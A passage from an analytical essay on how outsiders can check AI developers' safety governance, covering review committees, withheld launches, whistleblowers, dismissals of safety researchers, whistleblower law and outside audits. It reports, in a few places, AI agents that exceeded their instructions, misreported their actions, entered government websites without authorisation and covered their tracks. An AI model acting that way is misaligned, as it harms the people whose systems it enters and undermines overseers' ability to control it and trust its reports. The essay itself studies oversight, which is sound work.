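The calculation also covers only the models that reach the committee. Suppose two companies each develop 20 models. At the first, staff know that the committee will refuse a model with a serious flaw, so they drop eight flawed models and submit the other 12, which the committee approves. At the second, staff submit all 20, and the committee approves them without reading the reports. Neither committee has used its veto, but the first has kept eight flawed models off the market. To tell the two companies apart, an outsider would need to know how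 many models staff withdrew and why.

Withdrawals also limit what an outsider can infer from a lack of vetoes, especially when a committee is good at deterring bad proposals. Suppose an outsider thinks a committee is equally likely to be active or a rubber stamp, and expects an active committee to block 15% of the models it sees. An active committee would then have about a 14% chance of approving 12 in a row, while a rubber stamp would be certain to. Twelve approvals would lower the outsider's belief that the committee is active from 50% to about 12%. But if staff withdraw most of the weak models first, an active committee might block only 2% of those that remain. It would then have about a 78% chance of approving 12 in a row, and the same record would lower the outsider's belief only to about 44%.

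A committee can also change a launch without blocking it, for example by asking for another test or a stronger filter. The delays that Zico Kolter described in court are evidence that OpenAI's committee does act, but outsiders don't know how many models it reviewed. Two delays in 10 reviews would suggest a demanding committee, while two in 100 would suggest a lenient one or staff who rarely submit a bad model.

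### Launches and training runs that companies held back

OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety. Hale (2026) reports in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that the model did more than users had asked and misreported what it had done. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

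A company that cared only about sales might also have withheld the model, because both failures would put off customers. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files doesn't want the agent to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, a report from the news agency AFP, adds that OpenAI had found the model unreliable and that it frequently ignored instructions.

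OpenAI also had another product to show at its developer conference on 29 September, which made it easier to cancel Astra, the larger model. That day it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price.

OpenAI's Saachi Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and getting it to persist when a task gets hard. CBS News reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at persisting than earlier models. OpenAI was therefore giving up an improvement that many customers would have paid for, which favours the safety explanation.

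The announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House, when a company might want to appear cautious. But the Wall Street Journal broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date.

None of these accounts names the person or body that made the decision. If researchers raised the problem and executives agreed, the board committee may never have had to vote. Astra would then be a weak model that staff stopped before it reached the committee, and it would not appear in any count of the committee's vetoes.

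OpenAI also interrupted training twice that summer and autumn. On 18 August it said it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for deployment, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the company rewards it for doing them well. According to OpenAI's own *Path to Astra*, the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. In late September OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation.

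A pause in training can be a stronger sign of commitment than a late launch, because it delays every product that depends on the training. But in this case OpenAI also had strong technical and legal reasons to pause. Agents that leave their test environment can damage the company's own systems as well as other people's, and a developer that kept training them after such an incident would be in a much worse position if someone sued. Some outside evidence supports the view that the problem was real. According to The Straits Times, the cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security reported on 1 October that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into the government sites.

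Outsiders can't see a training pause directly, because no customer is waiting for a training run. They also had no way to predict when the September pause should end. NPR reports that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition doesn't specify what test the safeguards must pass or who must be confident in them.

Anthropic restricted access to a model instead of withholding it completely. Dario Amodei wrote that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence. In a reply that thezvi reprinted in full, Amodei estimated that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

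If Amodei is right about the cost, this is the strongest of these cases. A model that is very good at finding security flaws would have sold well, unlike one that ignores instructions, so the company had a commercial reason to release it and a safety reason to hold it back. The partners could confirm that they had access to the model months before the public did. And because Amodei gave a specific condition for the general release, outsiders could test whether the version released in June refused dangerous requests.

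But Amodei was defending Anthropic against a critic, and the estimate of what it lost is his own. Anthropic might have lost less than he suggests if it had too few chips to serve a large new model to everyone. The limited release also protected the company from blame for a wave of hacking, and could have won it favour with governments and security firms. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei conceded that people could suggest ulterior motives for each of the sacrifices he listed. Mowshowitz doubts that any of them was a scheme, but thinks that other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of them.

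Amodei's account doesn't mention the Long-Term Benefit Trust or a board committee. He wrote that "we" held the models back, which could mean that the directors insisted or that he made the decision himself.

Meta's case is the weakest. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg cited a delay to one of the company's Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He was implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and a voluntary delay supports that argument, so he had a reason to present it as a safety decision. Security flaws also commonly delay software. Even if safety was the only reason, Zuckerberg controls Meta through his shares, so the delay isn't evidence that anyone else there could have stopped the launch.

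### The Deployment Safety Board

A company can also launch a model without asking the people who are supposed to review it. Several former insiders say this happened with the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that Microsoft and OpenAI created to review their most capable models.

Microsoft described the board in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The two companies had set up its procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Their teams recorded in detail the risks they found and what they did about them. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4, and that Microsoft ran its own second safety review once a model was part of a product.

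Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). She said the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but the company needed to set a precedent for following its safety procedures reliably before the technology became more powerful.

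*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also describes a test in India that the Deployment Safety Board had not approved, and adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about it. In the winter of 2022, he told them that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

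In a third episode, former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, the Piedmont Exedra reports. That is a separate claim, because Altman could have been wrong about whether a model needed a review and the company could still have reviewed it. The lawyer said he expected to prove the claim when he questioned David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer doesn't help establish whether the release happened that way.

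The companies' published replies leave much of this unanswered. OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations about the India test and Altman's silence, according to Windows Central. In court, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. That may have helped OpenAI with the jury, but it is irrelevant to what Microsoft did in India.

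In early 2023, when Bing's chatbot was in the news for its strange replies, a Microsoft spokesperson had told Semafor that the company began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". This is compatible with Campbell's testimony. GPT-4 did not exist in 2020, so the tests must have begun with another model, but Microsoft could have added a version of GPT-4 later.

The India test probably happened much as Campbell described. She testified under oath, and she volunteered that the model was not very dangerous, which did not help the side that called her. Hagey's book gives the same account, although both may come from the same few people. The claims about what Altman told colleagues are harder to judge, because they depend on memories of conversations and several of the witnesses had fallen out with him. The claim about the three enhancements is an exception, because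 if the safety board kept a list of its approvals, anyone with access to it could check how many there were.

Directors have a legal right to see their company's records, but according to this account, the directors relied on the chief executive's summary of what the safety board had approved. Directors who can block a release need their own copy of the safety board's decisions. OpenAI's 2023 plan to send test reports to leaders and directors at the same time would have helped, but only for models that went through the process.

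The board may also have had little power over a partner that disagreed with it. OpenAI warned Microsoft about putting an early version of GPT-4 into Bing because of its "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, and Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Microsoft says it tested Bing Chat extensively, released it in stages and limited the length of conversations. It could have taken these precautions and still overruled the warning. But outsiders don't know whether the warning went through the joint board, so they can't tell whether Microsoft overruled the board or only OpenAI.

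### What a developer would have to publish

The most useful figure would be the number of reviews, because outsiders could compare it with the number of launches, which they can count. If a company launched 15 models in a year and its committee reviewed 12, at least three went out without a review. A veto count wouldn't show this, because the committee can't refuse a model it never sees. The company would have to say in advance which launches need a review. Otherwise it could call the other three launches tests or minor updates, as it might with a trial on real users in India.

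The company should also publish how many models staff withdrew before review, and what conditions the committee imposed on those it approved. These figures would help outsiders distinguish a committee that deters bad proposals from one that does nothing. But they are easy to inflate, because a committee could appear active by attaching a trivial condition, such as a longer model card, to every approval. Outsiders would need at least a short description of each condition, and could then check some of them against the released model.

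Outsiders would benefit from knowing how often executives or the full board overruled the committee. They would learn more from a single overruling with published reasons than from years of agreement, because they would see what the committee wanted and what the company did instead. If a company reported no overrulings, outsiders still couldn't tell whether executives deferred to the committee or the committee avoided asking for anything executives would refuse.

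Outsiders could answer some of these questions if companies published dated minutes. Kolter cited confidentiality when he declined to discuss the committee's decisions, and a company does have good reason to hide an unreleased model from its competitors, but that reason weakens with time. The Federal Reserve, whose deliberations can move markets, publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. Minutes of the GPT-4 reviews would be of little use to a competitor today. A company could remove details that would help someone build a weapon and publish the rest a year or two after each launch.

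Committee members may save their real arguments for a phone call if they know the public will read the minutes. To limit this, a company could require the committee to record every formal request and management's answer, even if the minutes leave out the discussion. Dates would also be useful. If the minutes showed that the committee had asked for a delay a month before engineers reported a technical problem, the company could not easily have invented the safety reason for the delay afterwards.

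No large AI developer appears to publish any of these records regularly. Apart from Kolter's testimony, the public has little more than Microsoft's statement that the joint board had reviewed "several" models. Companies publish their reasons for releasing some models in model cards and risk reports, but they choose which refusals to announce. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, companies alone also decide what the public learns about safety incidents. A yearly count of reviews, withdrawals, conditions and overrulings would fit on one page and need not name any unreleased models, so confidentiality is a poor reason not to publish it.

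## Whistleblowers, departing staff and court records

Almost everything the public knows about how OpenAI's safety bodies have used their powers came from people who dealt with those bodies. Outsiders did not learn that Zico Kolter's committee had asked for delays until he testified, and the claim that Microsoft had gone around the Deployment Safety Board came from former staff. Insiders can describe events that companies' publications seldom reveal, such as an executive overruling a reviewer or a team cutting its tests short to meet a launch date.

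The public hears from only a few insiders, and worried staff have more reason to speak out than contented ones. What insiders know also depends on their jobs. A researcher who tests models probably doesn't know what the directors said about the results, and a director may have read only a short summary of them. Former staff have no first-hand knowledge of whether the company fixed a problem after they left.

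Confidentiality agreements keep further details out of these accounts, often the ones that would let somebody else check the story. Employees who hold shares lose money if they damage the company's reputation, while a person who is suing the company or has joined a competitor may gain from doing so. Their accounts may still be true, but outsiders should give more weight to the parts that go against the teller's financial interest.

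### When a company buys silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that month that the agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused with nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

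Sam Altman apologised the day after the story. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause that threatened it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

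Because of the agreement, the earlier silence of OpenAI's former staff was very weak evidence that the company was keeping its promises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten safety researchers leave a company. If they are free to speak, each has a 40% chance of publicly criticising a company that breaks its safety promises and a 5% chance of criticising one that keeps them. If all ten stay silent, an outsider who was 50% confident that the company keeps its promises should become 99% confident. Now suppose an agreement silences nine out of ten of those who would have spoken. Silence from all ten should then raise the outsider's confidence only to 59%, but an outsider who didn't know about the agreement would still be 99% confident.

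Speaking out despite such an agreement is evidence of sincerity, and the evidence is strong in Kokotajlo's case because he was prepared to lose a fortune. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him as having lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly once AI became as capable as people. His willingness to lose the money doesn't show that this prediction was correct.

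In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking up. They also said whistleblower laws were little help, because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was still legal. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

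Former OpenAI staff no longer face the threat of losing vested equity, since the company backed down, but they still have to keep its secrets, and shareholders in a private company often need its cooperation to sell their shares. An outsider should find out what a former employee signed before drawing conclusions from their silence. Companies could make this easy by publishing their standard exit agreement, which shouldn't contain any trade secrets.

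### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The Straits Times reports that all three had recently posted about AI risk. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so.

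The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Today's models write out their reasoning as they work, and staff read this text to catch misbehaviour. Over the summer Balesni tried to get OpenAI and its competitors to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He shared his proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Balesni says he had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs.

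On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. To find the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of them had messaged Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had set the chats to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

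They say that OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, and that nobody told him what he had said or done wrong or put anything in writing. Balesni's understanding was that he was fired for talking too much to outside safety organisations.

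Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's inbox. According to Financial Express, she said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company did not object to the access itself. The spokeswoman also said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

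On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies. They denied leaking to The Information and wrote that they had acted within the company's norms. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion with outside researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups. The dismissals, they wrote, had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak".

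OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day that the company's investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said that "these decisions were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. The statement is therefore almost no evidence that it did. Published rules on contact with outside evaluators would be better evidence, because staff could hold the company to them.

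OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. It is also not known who leaked to The Information, though Greenblatt denies that he did. The deleted messages might have answered some of these questions, so their loss hurts whichever side is telling the truth. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and many people there do use them that way, but the evidence is still lost.

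The timing does little to show whether the dismissals were retaliation or happened for the reason OpenAI gave, since they followed both a leak and weeks of public criticism. It would be more useful to know how OpenAI treated employees who had used Signal for work, or had spoken just as freely to METR, but had never criticised the company. Retaliation becomes much more likely if OpenAI kept them on, while its own explanation becomes more likely if it has dismissed such staff too. Only OpenAI has the records needed to make this comparison.

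Two earlier disputes were similar. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues note, almost nobody can prove that a dismissal like hers was retaliation. Outsiders can't tell whether these cases form a pattern, because journalists write about dismissed safety staff far more than about dismissed salespeople, so the total number of people OpenAI dismisses for mishandling information is unknown to outsiders.

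Even if OpenAI had a good reason for the dismissals, they could make staff more guarded with evaluators, because its stated reasons included work with an outside evaluator. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid. His account is second-hand, and anyone who is afraid is unlikely to confirm it publicly.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Part of his reason was that people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Reuters quoted him in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

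Coxon could observe what his colleagues believed, and other evidence suggests that many insiders are worried. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of staff at the leading labs. People can sign such a petition without expecting AI to kill everyone, so it only partly supports Coxon's claim about his colleagues. The claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030 is a forecast, which Coxon could not verify by working at Anthropic.

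Coxon's alarm came partly from public information. He described METR's published report on the Hugging Face break-in as a turning point for him, so an outsider who has already read that report shouldn't count his reaction to it as further evidence about the incident. Neither of his claims is evidence about whether a structural commitment was kept, because both could be true at a company that had kept every promise about its trust and its safety policy.

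David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, resigned later that month and criticised the company in The Atlantic. Geo News (2026) reports that he blamed its "unimpeded optimism" for making things dangerous. His resignation and public criticism are observed facts, but the optimism is his judgement of the company's culture, and a colleague who attended the same meetings could see it as confidence.

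Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI in 2024 shows why it is useful to separate observation from judgement. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which nobody could verify, and that his team had been short of compute, which other team members could confirm. Departing staff who want outsiders to check their account should describe what they asked for, when they asked, and who refused.

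### What whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws bar employers from punishing people for reporting certain things to certain recipients. The table compares California's SB 53, the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress has not passed, and the European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019.

| Law | People covered | Permitted recipients | Permitted subjects | Breach of a voluntary commitment |
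|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Probably, if the commitment is in the published safety framework |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues who can act | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Only if it is also one of these |
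| EU directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work, including former staff | The company's own channel, public authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Only if it also breaches one of those laws |

SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic danger, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53 itself, for example by not following its own framework. Sayidali and colleagues omit this second protection when they describe the law as covering safety disclosures only if the risk is catastrophic. An employee who reports that the company skipped a review promised in its framework should therefore be protected, although no court appears to have ruled on this. An employee who reports a broken promise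 from a blog post, such as OpenAI's 20% compute pledge, probably would not be, unless the breach created a catastrophic danger.

A company that puts little in its legally binding framework therefore also limits what its staff can safely report. SB 53 does require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and brief officers and directors quarterly. If a company complies, its directors cannot easily claim they were not told.

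Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects people who take their concerns to a journalist or an outside evaluator. Even if Korbak and Balesni's account is entirely accurate, SB 53 would probably not cover their conversations with METR and Greenblatt, though it might cover warnings they gave their managers. If one of them sued and showed that a protected warning had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A lawsuit could therefore reveal the reasons OpenAI has kept private.

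The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the US Congress, would go further. Workers would only need to reasonably believe they are reporting a violation or a danger. Those who win their case would get their job back with double the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could therefore not stop former staff from going to a regulator or to Congress, but they could still breach it by criticising the company in a newspaper.

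Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate had not begun debating its version of that bill by early November. Bills that this Congress does not pass lapse when it ends in early January 2027.

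In Europe, the directive allows workers to go public if the company and the authorities have failed to act in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent. Companies choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, so breaking it is not in itself a breach of the AI Act. But signatories use the code to show that they meet the Act's requirements, so a serious departure from it could be evidence of a breach that staff may report. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it may do little for a researcher who works in San Francisco for a company based there.

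Anthropic's staff gained another protection when its shares began trading. Federal law forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud on shareholders. If the company had lied in its prospectus about the Long-Term Benefit Trust's powers, an employee could report that as shareholder fraud. The SEC can also pay a whistleblower 10 to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million, whereas the AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no reward.

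### What happens in other industries

Rewards seem to affect whether people blow the whistle. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Excluding cases that the companies revealed themselves, employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, regulators outside the financial markets 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

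In health care, whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers from fraud against it. One study found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries, and found no evidence that the rewards led to more frivolous suits. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said that they had been dismissed, had left under pressure or had lost responsibilities for speaking up. That figure relies on the whistleblowers' own accounts, and the study leaves out frauds that nobody discovered. Still, outsiders have reason not to treat employees' silence as proof that a company has done nothing wrong. Employees did not expose most of these frauds, and fraud is illegal, while breaking a promise about safety often isn't.

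Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million internal reports from NAVEX Global, a firm that runs reporting hotlines. They compared how heavily listed American companies used their reporting systems. An increase in use of one standard deviation, a fairly large difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

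Many internal reports can therefore be a good sign, because they may mean that staff trust the channel and managers hear about problems early. The study can't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits, since well-run companies may simply have both more reports and fewer suits, and many reports to such hotlines concern ordinary workplace disputes. But it does suggest that AI developers could publish the number of safety reports per thousand staff and the share they investigated. This would give outsiders some evidence that people use the channel, and a count of zero would be more worrying than a count of thirty.

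### Evidence people had to give

Courts and official investigators can get evidence from people who would not volunteer it. The witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* had to answer under oath, and opposing lawyers could challenge their answers. The parties also had to hand over emails and messages that people wrote before they knew a court would read them. Messages written during the week of a launch are usually better evidence of what happened than what people remember three years later.

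Ilya Sutskever's pretrial testimony in that case also shows how a document can look stronger than it is. In 2023 he sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, much of it supported by screenshots. He testified that most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati and that he had not checked some of the claims with the other people involved. A reader of the memo might not have realised how much of the evidence came from one colleague.

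A lawsuit also reveals only what is relevant to the legal dispute. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so testimony about safety reviews came out as a side effect. He owns a competitor, and both sides chose witnesses who would help them win. Judges can keep commercially sensitive exhibits sealed, and a settlement can end a case before anyone testifies.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began a broad investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. The Straits Times reports that the investigation's scope is unclear. The agency can demand internal documents and sworn answers, and sue a company for deceiving consumers. A false claim that an independent committee approves every model might count as deception if it influenced customers. But the agency normally keeps what it collects confidential and may close an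 investigation without publishing its findings, so outsiders may learn very little about either company.

Congressional inquiries are more likely to produce public records, because committees can hold televised hearings and publish what they receive. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September 2026, Axios reported. A senator's letter can only request information, but a committee can issue a subpoena. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Politicians choose targets and questions for political reasons, so the documents and sworn answers from a hearing deserve more weight than the speeches.

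Company-commissioned inquiries depend on whether staff feel safe talking to investigators. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the review of Altman's 2023 dismissal gave employees no way to share information confidentially. The review found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but if the investigators offered no confidentiality, they may not have heard from the employees with the most to lose by talking.

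### Counting origins

When several people tell the same story, an outsider should count how many of them learned it separately. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that executives overruled a safety committee. An insider who was in the room has a 40% chance of describing the override if it happened, and a 10% chance of describing one if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so one account raises the outsider's belief from 20% to 50%. A second independent account raises it to 80%, and a third to 94%.

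If the second and third speakers heard the story from the first, belief should stay at 50%, however many newspapers print it. Even a suspicion of a common origin greatly weakens the second account. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second speaker is only repeating the first, and that anyone who had heard the story would repeat it. The second account is then 70% likely if the override happened and 55% likely if it didn't. The ratio of those probabilities is about 1.3, down from 4, so the account raises belief only from 50% to 56%.

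A single document can be stronger evidence than two independent witnesses. If 40% of overrides would leave a dated email behind, and such an email would turn up in only 2% of cases without one, the email is 20 times as likely to turn up when an override happened. Finding it would raise the estimated probability of an override from 20% to 83%, slightly more than the two witnesses would.

The number of independent sources also depends on the claim. Wang, Korbak and Balesni are three witnesses to OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers, which the company confirms. OpenAI held their final meetings simultaneously, so each is the only one of the three who witnessed what the company said in their own meeting. None of them was present when OpenAI decided to dismiss them, so their joint letter counts as one well-informed inference about the company's motive.

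## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Insiders choose what to disclose, and they can misremember it. An inspector with enough access can read the records and ask for ones that nobody volunteered. A few AI developers now give outsiders this kind of access, but mostly to study models and the pace of research, and the developers largely control the terms.

### What a full audit would cover

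*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that auditors verify a company's claims about its safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

The audit would also cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to test one model and then draw a conclusion about the organisation. A model could pass every test before its launch while staff use a more dangerous one internally with fewer safeguards. The auditor would therefore examine governance as well as software and hardware, and could interview staff. With that access, the auditor could routinely check many structural commitments, for example by counting the committee's meetings and adding up the chip-hours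 used for safety research.

The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit covers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly the properties of one system | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less on the company's word | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for leading developers |
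| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out major deception by the company | The same full range | Not yet feasible |

An auditor can rule out that the company is hiding something important only at AAL-4. At the other levels, a clean result means that the auditor found nothing wrong in what it saw. An AAL-1 auditor might confirm that a company has a document describing a release veto. An AAL-2 auditor could ask for records of the veto's use and question the committee's members, but a company willing to forge the records might still fool the auditor.

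Audit results also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. They would let companies publish a redacted version, as long as the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator receive the full one. Three of these authors work at METR, the nonprofit that does much of this auditing today, so they have an interest in the idea. Readers have reason to be cautious about their call for more auditing, but that interest has little bearing on whether the four levels are a sensible way to sort audits.

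### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so the study took roughly half a year of one person's work.

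*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, headcount, staff surveys, the amount of code staff produced, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which left out some especially sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

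METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes one way of analysing the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

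METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. Those numbers came from interviews and informal polls on Slack, and METR found them hard to interpret.

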